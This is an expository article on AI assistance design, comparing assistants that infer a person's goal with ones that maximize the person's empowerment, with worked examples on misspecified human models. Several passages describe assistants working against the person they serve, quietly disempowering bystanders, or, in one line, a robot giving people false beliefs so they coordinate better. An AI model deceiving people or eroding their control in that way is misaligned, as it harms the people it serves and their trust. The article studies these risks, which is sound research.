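# Does helping people without inferring their goals fail more mildly?

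## Helping with and without guessing a person's goal

In research on AI assistance, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Some researchers propose that an AI assistant, such as a robot in a shared workspace or software that shares control of a vehicle with its user, should try to increase the person's empowerment without working out what they want. In the more established design, the assistant estimates the person's goal from their behaviour and then pursues it. Supporters of empowerment argue, among other things, that measuring empowerment badly does less damage than inferring the wrong goal. Judging that argument requires knowing something about what each kind of assistant computes and what its designers have to supply.

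Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), illustrate the contrast with a robot that operates four doors in front of a person. Under the established approach, the robot estimates which door the person is heading for and opens it. Under the other approach, it works out which doors would let the person reach more places. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so the robot opens B and C and lets the person choose.

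### Estimating what the person wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the setting for the established design as an assistance game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and both actions. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of state and actions, and includes a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. Both players receive the same reward at every step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

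The robot in this game has a fixed objective, which is to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what θ is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of people whose morning behaviour often shows that they want coffee. A robot can learn this by watching them, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. They also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief (its current probabilities for the different values of θ), so the robot need not remember the whole history of the game.

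Reward inference is the procedure that produces this belief. In the simplest version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe, the players take turns, and a round goes as follows:

1. The human acts, and the robot observes the action.
2. For each candidate θ, the robot uses a human model to calculate how likely a person with that θ would be to act this way.
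3. The robot multiplies its earlier probability for each θ by that likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one (this is Bayes' rule).
4. The robot scores each of its own possible actions by the reward it expects under the new belief, and favours the actions with high scores.

When θ simply encodes which one of several target states the person wants, reward inference reduces to goal inference.

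Step 2 needs an actual formula for human behaviour, and nearly everyone starts from the same one. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. As Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for the simple case in which each option leads to one definite course of events, the probability that the person picks option c from a set of options C is

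$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where r(c) is the reward of option c. For a single step in a longer task, the total reward that the person can expect after the step takes the place of r(c). The parameter β, the "rationality constant" in *Human irrationality* (2021), sets how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the choice settles on the best options. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this is still the standard model of human decisions, and the usual practice is to treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of a person's feedback.

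Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. They assume only that the person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the one given by the Boltzmann formula is the most random, so it assumes the least beyond this. A wider margin gives a lower β.

The larger β is, the more a person's first step changes the robot's belief about their goal. A person stands in a corridor with the kitchen to the left and the study to the right, and the robot gives each goal a probability of 0.5. A step towards the goal is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0. The person steps left. With β = 1, a person who wants the kitchen steps left with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a person who wants the study does so with probability 0.27. The robot's probability for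 the kitchen therefore rises to 0.73, and a second step left raises it to 0.88. With β = 5, the first step alone raises it to 0.993. With β = 0, it stays at 0.5 however far the person walks.

The options can be less obvious than left and right. Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to a person who switches a robot off in a panic. The person could have done nothing instead, so the robot should conclude that the person preferred it to stop there rather than do whatever it was about to do. Almost any behaviour can become evidence about the reward once a designer has specified what else the person could have done.

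In all of these calculations the person simply acts on the goal. In a full solution of the assistance game, the person can also act to inform the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person can sometimes do better by choosing an action that earns less reward but gives the robot more information, and a robot that accounts for this treats the person's actions partly as messages. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the person's side pedagogic and the robot's side pragmatic. Exact solutions take too much computation in most practical problems, and the mainstream methods still assume that the person acts as if the robot were not there.

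### Measuring influence instead

The second design borrows its central quantity from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. It treats the person's actions as a transmitted message, the world as the channel, and the state that results as what comes out at the other end. The mutual information between actions A and resulting state S is the amount, in bits, that the state reveals on average about the actions:

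$$I(A; S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here H(S), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the state beforehand, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Empowerment is the largest value that this quantity can take. In the form that Du and colleagues use, the empowerment of a person in state s is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid s)} I(A_1, \dots, A_T;\ S_T \mid s)$$

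The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over sequences of T actions, where the designer chooses the horizon T. The formula contains no goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximizing distribution as a device for scoring the state; it does not predict behaviour.

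Take a person who will be in one of four rooms T steps from now, and who can reliably get to whichever room they choose. Their actions settle the outcome completely, so H(S | A) is zero, and what remains is to make H(S) as large as possible. It is largest when all four rooms are equally likely:

$$\mathcal{E} = -4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If someone locks three of the rooms, the person ends up in the fourth whatever they do, and the result is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that this shortcut also works in any other world without chance, because empowerment there equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. Doubling that number adds one bit, while adding a second door into a room that was already open adds nothing.

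Chance lowers empowerment because it makes a person's influence less reliable. Suppose the person reaches the four rooms by a lift that stops at random, whichever button they press. They may still end up in any of the four, but their actions make no difference, so their empowerment is zero. If the lift goes to the chosen room 70% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random, their empowerment is about 0.64 bits, less than a third of what a working lift would give.

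Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a variant that they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\ s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, meaning how likely each is to take a given action in each state. The human's action at time t is a^H_t, and s⁺ is a state drawn from a random number of steps into the future, with distant states less likely than near ones (at γ = 0.9 it lies about ten steps ahead on average). Empowerment, the older quantity, scores a single state by the most influence a person could have from it with the best possible choice of actions. Effective empowerment instead measures the influence of the actions the person actually tends to take, one action at a time, and adds up the results over the whole interaction.

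In the example with the rooms, a person who always walks into the same room has 2 bits of empowerment, but their action carries no information about where they will be because that was already certain. If they instead split their visits evenly between two of the rooms, their action carries 1 bit. Over any fixed stretch of time, the realized figure cannot exceed the potential one because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, the potential figure is the maximum over a set of possible behaviours that includes the person's real behaviour.

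### From an agent's own motive to an assistant's objective

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment as a score for an agent to use for itself, not to help others. They wanted a utility function, a score that tells an organism or robot which situations to prefer, that would not need redesigning for every species and task. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. This first version of empowerment measured an agent's options as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own sensor, so influence that the agent could never perceive did not count.

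Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, turned the measure towards the person whom a robot works beside. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, the first of which forbids harm to humans. They proposed that a robot choose its own actions so as to maximize the human's empowerment, and offered this as a rough, computable counterpart to the first rule. In one of their scenarios a laser beam bars a person's way, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands where its body blocks the beam. Salge and Polani combined this with two further quantities, the robot's empowerment over its own surroundings and the human's influence on what the robot senses, and they regarded the whole scheme as secondary to the robot's main job. (A 2016 project had already used similar measures to steer a computer-controlled companion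 in a dungeon game.)

Du and colleagues then made human empowerment the thing that a learning assistant is trying to achieve. Their assistant learns by trial and error to maximize

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human. The first term covers whatever does not depend on the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient c_emp sets how much weight empowerment gets. Du and colleagues call the method goal-agnostic. They claim priority only for using the concept successfully with real people, in a user study.

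Later work still avoids inferring the person's goal but changes how it measures their power. Effective empowerment is one such change, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes a larger one. For each goal g in a list of possible goals, the robot estimates the probability C_g that the person would attain g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The person's power is then log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, where the exponent ζ, greater than 1, favours reliable attainment. If the possible goals are the four rooms and the person can attain each of them for certain, their power is again 2 bits.

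### What a goal-agnostic assistant still needs

This kind of assistant doesn't need a belief about what the person's goal is. It still needs the following, which its designers must supply or it must learn, and any of which can be wrong.

- The person's possible actions. The maximum runs over these, so the assistant needs some account of what the person is able to do. In one of the test worlds that Du and colleagues built, the assistant assumes that the person can move into any free neighbouring square. Effective empowerment depends on observing the actions that the person takes, which Myers and colleagues list among the main limitations of their method, since actions can be hard to observe in practice.
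- A description of states. Two outcomes count as different only if the description separates them. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right: the outcome is the same if only the visible page counts, and different if the feeling in the hands counts too. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) this choice takes the form of a "sensor", a matrix that picks out the components of the future state over which influence counts.
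- A horizon. In the formula of Du and colleagues this is T, and in effective empowerment γ plays a similar part. A person who needs five steps to reach any of the four rooms has none of them within reach at T = 3.
- A prediction of what follows from the person's actions. Salge and Polani assume at the outset that the agent already has a sufficiently accurate model of the next moments. The prediction has to take in the assistant's own conduct as well, because what a person can bring about depends on what the assistant does in the meantime. Du and colleagues simulate random sequences of actions and look at how widely the end states differ. Myers and colleagues do without a simulator and train a neural network on past interaction to estimate how much the person's current action changes the odds of each future state.
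- In some versions, a human model. Empowerment in the original sense needs none, since the maximum covers every possible way of behaving. Effective empowerment needs a record of how the person really behaves, though no theory of why. Heitzig and Potham need a full model of how a person would act under each possible goal. That is the same kind of model that reward inference uses in its second step, but their robot never uses it to update a belief about which goal is the real one.

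## What it means for an assistant to fail mildly

Both designs rest on assumptions that can be wrong. The claim is that when they are, an assistant that measures empowerment badly does less damage than one that infers the wrong goal.

The claim that empowerment fails more mildly than goal inference is only about how bad each method's failures are, so empowerment could still be the weaker method when all goes well. Du and colleagues concede this and recommend goal inference when the list of possible goals is short and contains the right one.

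### Who has claimed what

Several sources contain parts of the argument, but none contains all of it. Du and colleagues recommend their method for situations where "the risks of assisting with an incorrect goal are too high". In one of their simulations, heavy blocks hem a person in on a grid, and only the assistant can move them. An assistant that is mistaken or unsure about the goal sometimes puts a block on the square the person is trying to reach. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence about the goal, and the two stay stuck until time runs out. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant trying to increase the person's empowerment would move the block away.

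In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues write that slightly misspecified reward functions can lead to catastrophic outcomes, by which they mean directly harmful behaviour by the assistant. Because their own method never models the person's reward, they say it avoids "some of these issues", but they don't claim it avoids all of them. The main safety risk they see in maximizing empowerment is that it may conflict with what the person wants. For example, a family that decides to have a child gives up many possible holidays, and nobody wants an assistant that stands in the way for that reason.

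Heitzig and Potham (2025) address safety most directly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they give a "cautious assessment" that an objective based on human power might be safer than one based directly on utility. They avoid inferring people's actual goals because goals change and can't be determined from behaviour or predicted with certainty. Their 2026 paper adds the working hypothesis that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. Their measure counts attainable goals, so results about it don't automatically apply to the measures of influence that the other two groups use.

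### The argument in six steps

Put together, these pieces give the following argument:

1. Every human model is somewhat wrong.
2. An assistant that reasons from a wrong human model can become confident in a wrong reward.
3. An assistant that pursues a wrong reward can work directly against the person.
4. Errors in measuring empowerment only make the help less useful, because blocking the person lowers the score that the assistant is trying to raise.
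5. The worst cases under empowerment are therefore milder than the worst cases under reward inference.
6. Milder worst cases are reason enough to prefer empowerment.

Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that researchers can build more accurate models of human behaviour, but that it will never be realistic to build one entirely free of misspecification. Misspecification is an error in the assumptions themselves, so more data under the same assumptions does not remove it. This is also a problem for some versions of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on a human model, and they warn that a convenient but inaccurate one could lead to "wishful thinking".

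The second step depends on the robot being confident, because a robot that is still unsure can hedge or wait. If β is 5 and the person in the corridor this time wants the kitchen, but first takes two steps towards the study to put down an umbrella, the robot's probability for the study rises from 0.5 to 0.99995. Its hypotheses don't include a detour to put down an umbrella, so nothing in the calculation indicates a mistake.

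Working against the person, as in the third step, is possible but not inevitable. In Du and colleagues' example of the four doors, the robot wrongly infers that the person wants door B and opens it. The person, who wanted door C, is no worse off. On the grid, a similar mistake puts a block on the goal. The outcome depends on whether help towards one goal gets in the way of another.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is too strong as worded. An assistant can only try to raise its estimate of the person's empowerment, so blocking the person lowers the score only if the estimate reflects the block. When Du and colleagues used their quick estimate, based on the spread of simulated end states, its inaccuracy occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

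Even with perfect measurement, the step can fail, because empowerment is a total over all outcomes. Suppose a person can reach four rooms, and the assistant can open two more by permanently locking one of the four. The person then has five options, and their empowerment rises from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32. If the locked room was the one they wanted, the assistant has blocked their goal and improved its score. A more defensible version of the step is that shutting a person out of *most* outcomes lowers an accurate score. The argument then depends on the person's real goal seldom being among the few outcomes that the assistant closes off.

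The fifth step follows only if the third and fourth hold. The sixth is a judgement about how much everyday usefulness to give up for protection against rare disasters, and the answer may well depend on how capable the assistant is.

### Five things that "mild" can mean

People who call a failure mild may be talking about how steeply the help gets worse, whether it gets worse suddenly, how bad it can get, whether anyone can undo the damage, or whether the person being helped notices the failure. An assistant can do well on some of these and badly on others.

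Steepness is the rate at which the person's losses grow as the assistant's error grows. Skalse and Abate ask whether a small amount of misspecification in reward inference leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward, and they conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. Even if losses grow slowly with error, the person can still lose a lot if designers typically make large errors.

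Sudden jumps come partly from how an assistant picks its actions. If it always takes the top-scoring action, a tiny change in its estimates can make it switch between two actions with nearly equal scores, even though the consequences for the person may be very different. Soft maximization smooths out this switch by choosing higher-scoring actions more often without always taking the best. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2 raised to the power β_r × Q, where Q is the action's score in bits and β_r sets how strongly the assistant favours high scores. Suppose β_r is 5 and the first of two actions scores 0.1 bits higher. The assistant takes the first action 59% of the time. If a small error reverses the difference, that falls to 41%, whereas a strict maximizer would go from always taking it to never taking it. The drawback is that an assistant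 with the same β_r will still take an action that is a full bit worse about 3% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham want soft maximization mainly to protect against whatever their measure misses. But a robot that infers rewards can also use soft maximization, so that alone is no reason to prefer empowerment.

The six-step argument relies on the sense of "fail mildly" that concerns how bad the help can get. Saying that errors make help "less useful" suggests that the person still does at least as well as they would have without help. Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as errors grow and never drops below a tolerable level.

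Whether a failure counts as mild depends on what it is compared with. In the grid simulation, the blocks trap the person at the start, so without an assistant they would almost never reach the goal. If goal inference fails and the assistant blocks the goal, the person is still no worse off than they would have been alone, so by that standard the failure is mild.

Another common baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which Myers and colleagues use. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar baseline for bystanders, people who share a space with the assistant's user. It measures harm to a bystander as their effective empowerment under a reference assistant, such as a random one, minus their effective empowerment under the trained one. Where random moves tend to get in people's way, a random assistant is an easier baseline to beat than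 no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also show why the choice of what to measure against the baseline matters. A person may still be able to end up in any state that was open to them before, but only because others bring it about. A measure of reachable states then shows no loss, but effective empowerment falls because the person's own actions make less difference.

Reversibility is hard to judge because a mistake that could easily be undone may still last. The block on the goal square is easy to move, but it stays there because the person's waiting gives the assistant no reason to move it. Heitzig and Potham argue that their own measure of power would make a robot careful about irreversible actions. In one of their models, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and values each later step 1% less than the one before, and the best robot acts on an order only after one confirmation.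 They add that a robot maximizing empowerment in the information-theoretic sense would have no reason to ask, since that measure doesn't account for human mistakes. This caution therefore comes from one particular measure of power, and helping without inferring goals does not guarantee it.

A failure that is mild in the other senses can be harder to notice. Someone whose goal is blocked knows at once that something is wrong and can switch the assistant off, but slow losses give no such signal. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which gradually makes it harder for the rest of the team to organize its work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, found severe disempowerment in only a small percentage of them. But so many people use these systems that potentially disempowering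 interactions still happen thousands of times a day. The study also warns that optimizing assistants for short-term user satisfaction may undermine long-term empowerment, and satisfied users have little reason to complain. An assistant with a power-based objective can also fail in ways people don't notice. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs led them to coordinate better.

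### Average and worst case can disagree

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working alone succeeds at a task 60% of the time. If an assistant infers the person's goal and acts on it, they succeed 100% of the time when the inference is right and 0% when it is wrong. If the assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, they succeed 90% of the time when it measures empowerment exactly and 75% when it misestimates.

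| How often goal inference is wrong | Average success with goal inference | With exact empowerment | With misestimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 15% | 85% | 90% | 75% |
| 30% | 70% | 90% | 75% |

If the empowerment assistant measures empowerment exactly, goal inference has the better average as long as it is wrong less than 10% of the time. That threshold rises to 17.5% if the empowerment assistant misestimates in half of all cases, and to 25% if it always misestimates. The worst case is 0% for goal inference and 75% for empowerment, however rarely either one goes wrong.

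Someone who looks only at the worst case would choose empowerment there too, and would give up at least 10 percentage points of success on nearly every task to avoid a failure that almost never happens. That could be sensible if the failure is a fatal accident but seems absurd if it is a door that stays shut. The sixth step of the argument therefore needs a premise about the stakes.

An average error rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across people. A 5% error rate could mean that everyone gets the wrong help on one task in twenty, or that one person in twenty gets the wrong help every time because the human model cannot accommodate how they behave. In the second case, those people would do much better with no assistant. This pattern is a real concern when the human model is misspecified, because the assistant applies the same wrong assumption to the same person's unusual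 habits on every task.

The example also assumes the fourth step of the argument, because it sets misestimated empowerment at 75%, above the 60% that the person manages alone. If the figure were 40%, empowerment would still have the milder worst case of the two methods, but misestimated empowerment would be worse than no help.

### When are two errors the same size?

A fair test would give both assistants equally large errors and see which assistant does more damage. But the sizes of the errors are hard to compare, because one error is in a reward function and the other is in a quantity measured in bits.

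Even two reward functions are hard to compare. The obvious measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values, but Skalse and Abate show that it can be very large for rewards that rank every option the same way and very small for rewards that rank them in reverse. Suppose a person's true reward is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. An inferred reward of 1,000 for the kitchen and 0 for the study is 999 away from the truth, yet it leads to the same help. Now suppose the true reward is 0.001 for the kitchen and 0 for the study, and the robot infers the reverse. The distance is only about 0.0014, but the robot will always head for the wrong room.

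Better measures ignore differences that do not affect behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes EPIC, which first removes potential shaping, meaning bonuses and penalties that change the reward of individual steps without changing which behaviour is best. EPIC then converts the correlation ρ between the two rewards into a distance, √(1 − ρ)/√2, which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Skalse and Abate use a related measure, STARC, which also runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

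*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such a distance should place upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, which is the most the person could lose, measured by their true reward, because the assistant optimized the wrong one. A small distance then guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means the loss could be large.

Errors in estimating empowerment raise similar problems. Myers and colleagues note that their estimate may be off by a constant, which doesn't affect what the assistant does. An estimate that is 10 bits too high everywhere is harmless, but an error of a tenth of a bit about one door can make the assistant open the wrong one.

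The number of bits also doesn't determine how many goals a person attains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals and three time steps, in which a robot has two options. It can block all four goals and leave the person a board of seven switches that serve no goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, worth 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. The first option scores 5.3 bits higher, but it reduces the person's chance of attaining their goal from 100% to zero.

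Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that case to make the point. They also generated 50,000 random one-step situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that none of the person's influence was over irrelevant switches. Empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.58 with a score that rises with the person's chances of attaining their goals, so the two measures put roughly four in five pairs of situations in the same order. Bits are some guide to usefulness in these conditions, but a one-bit error does not harm the person by a fixed amount.

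A researcher could get around the problem by giving both assistants the same faulty assumption. This works for reward inference and Heitzig and Potham's measure, because both can be given the same wrong β. It works less well for empowerment in the original sense, which has no β, and a fault in simulating the person's random moves would hurt only the empowerment assistant. Defining errors as equal when they do equal damage would not help, because the test is supposed to measure that damage.

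Researchers can still make a more modest comparison by choosing mistakes that designers might realistically make and counting how often the person succeeds. The outcome then depends heavily on which mistakes they choose. In the grid simulation, Du and colleagues handicapped goal inference by leaving the true goal off its list of possible goals, and empowerment by replacing it with a rough estimate. Both are plausible mistakes, but there is no common scale for comparing their sizes.

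## How a wrong model of a person produces a confidently wrong reward

The second step of the argument for empowerment is that a robot with a wrong model of a person can become confident in a wrong reward. This can happen even if the robot calculates correctly, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the robot's list with one another.

### Belief moves to the least bad hypothesis

Suppose the list contains two goals, A and B, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. The person wants C, which isn't on the list. C is in roughly the same direction as B, so each step the person takes is 1.5 times as likely for someone who wants B as for someone who wants A. Each step therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.5. After ten steps the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the robot is 98% confident that the person wants B. After twenty steps the odds are about 3,300 to 1, so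 watching for longer makes the robot more confident in the wrong goal.

The ratio of 1.5 doesn't show how badly both goals fit. Suppose a person who wants A would take each of these steps with probability 0.2, a person who wants B with probability 0.3, and a person who wants C with probability 0.9. The ten steps are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times more probable under C than under B. This doesn't affect the robot's belief, because its calculation leaves out C.

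Real steps vary, but the same thing happens on average. Let p(a) be how often the person really takes action a, and let q_A(a) and q_B(a) be how often the human model predicts it under each goal. If the observations are independent, each one changes the logarithm of the odds for B against A by an average of

$$\sum_a p(a) \log \frac{q_B(a)}{q_A(a)} = D(p \,\|\, q_A) - D(p \,\|\, q_B)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies match the real ones and grows as they fit worse. If B fits even slightly better than A, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the number of observations. With a longer list, almost all the probability ends up on whichever goal has the smallest divergence, however large that divergence is. (If two goals fit equally badly, the robot can become nearly certain of one and later nearly certain of the other.)

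An assistant can also infer the wrong goal when the true goal is among the candidates it considers. If its model of the person is wrong, it mispredicts how they would act on the true goal, and another goal may then fit their behaviour better.

### Mistakes about what the person could do or see

To use the Boltzmann formula, the robot needs to know which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the robot is wrong about those options. In their opening example, a shopper notices only the flashy, expensive packet of peanuts and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

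In the worst cases, the robot's belief moves towards the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person wants as short a walk as possible, and roadworks leave them only two routes, of 8 and 10 minutes. They take the 8-minute one. The robot doesn't know about the roadworks and thinks the options were 3, 5 and 8 minutes. It considers two hypotheses, that each extra minute is worth −1 or +1 to the person. With β = 1, someone who dislikes walking would choose the longest of those three routes with probability 0.006, and someone who likes walking with probability 0.95. This one choice raises the robot's probability that the person likes long walks from 0.5 to 0.994. If the robot had known the real options, the same choice would have raised its probability that the person dislikes long walks from 0.5 to 0.88.

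A full reversal of this kind requires the person's choice to be the worst option on the robot's list. That can happen only if the list includes better options that the person didn't have and leaves out worse ones that they did. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers include too many options rather than too few, which makes this combination less likely. In the roadworks example, though, adding the 10-minute route to the robot's list only lowers its confidence in the wrong belief from 0.994 to 0.95.

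The robot can also be wrong about how far ahead the person plans. *Human irrationality* simulates a person on a small icy grid with two rewards, one near and one far. The person plans at most four steps ahead, which is too few to reach the far reward, so they head for the near one. A robot that treats this person as Boltzmann-rational concludes that they value the near reward nearly as much as the far one.

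The same paper tests several biases in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. It scores the robot by the final probability it gives to the person's true reward. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can score worse than ignoring the person and keeping the prior. In many cases, the robot did better by assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped, such as steep discounting for someone who plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

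The damage comes from the mismatch between the person and the model, not from short-sightedness itself. In a driving simulation from the same paper, drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed, while drivers who planned seven steps ahead all behaved much the same. A robot with the right model learned about half of what there was to know about the first group's preferences and almost nothing about the second group's.

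### How small an error is enough?

If a nearly correct human model always led to a nearly correct reward, designers could reduce errors in the reward by improving their models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) look for such a guarantee in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their robot picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. They measure the error in the human model by the divergence D between real and assumed behaviour, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

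Their first result is negative. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and for every reward, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two rewards.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the construction with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 0 prefers small numbers, and someone with θ near 1 prefers large ones. The person picks 1, so the robot infers that θ is near 1. But their true θ is near 0. If θ is below 0.001, the person overvalues a tiny interval around 1, giving it a billion times its normal weight in their choices. This quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow.

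Hong and colleagues call this adversarial and unlikely in practice, which seems right. The quirk has to affect exactly the action the robot happens to observe, and a person with such a narrow quirk would almost never produce that observation.

Their second result is a guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

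Here θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ is the inferred one, while π* is the person's real behaviour and π̃ is the behaviour the robot assumes. The right-hand side averages over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the squared reward error, so the bound on the reward error falls by about 29%.

The guarantee requires that only one reward fits the observations best and that behaviour is "strongly log-concave" in the reward, with c measuring how strongly. The second condition means roughly that if raising the reward parameter θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a 3 × 3 grid on which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

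The limit can also be very loose. For a person who discounts the future at γ* when the robot assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. For comparison, a model that gave one chance in a million to something the person always does would have a divergence of about 14. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but only experiments can show how large it is.

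The experiments are encouraging because the reward error grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model in every test. On three grids, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, where the player must land a spacecraft on a pad, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning.

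Ten real people then played the game. They tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then changed the robot's model of the human step by step from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small modelling error could produce a terrible reward.

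These tests are easy, however, because the robot lacks only one number in each, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The ten players were also pooled into one policy, so nobody tested how badly the robot would misread an unusual player.

Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic, largely because they allow the reward to be almost anything. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates many errors if the robot only needs to find the best behaviour, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about where actions lead.

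Their 2024 paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards.

The reason is potential shaping, which adds bonuses and penalties to a reward without changing the best behaviour. Suppose the robot assumes the person's discount factor is 0.90 and considers a reward that includes a bonus of 900 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. For someone who leaves one step after entering, the penalty is worth 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. The robot therefore expects the same behaviour with or without them and can't determine from observation which reward is right. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 and the visit has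 a net value of −10. If everything else at stake is worth about 1, that changes what the person should do. Because the bonus and penalty can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount factor is enough to cause this.

In the grid experiments by Hong and colleagues, the robot is given every reward except the goal's, so its inference excludes such bonuses. Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results may not hold if designers restrict the possible rewards to a set that still includes the true one. So the disagreement is about how much designers can safely assume about what people want.

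Some of the errors that Skalse and Abate count as large may also matter little. They prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent, because they behave almost identically whichever option they prefer. Such a person loses little when the robot gets their preference backwards, but Skalse and Abate's distance measure still counts the error as large because it ignores how much is at stake.

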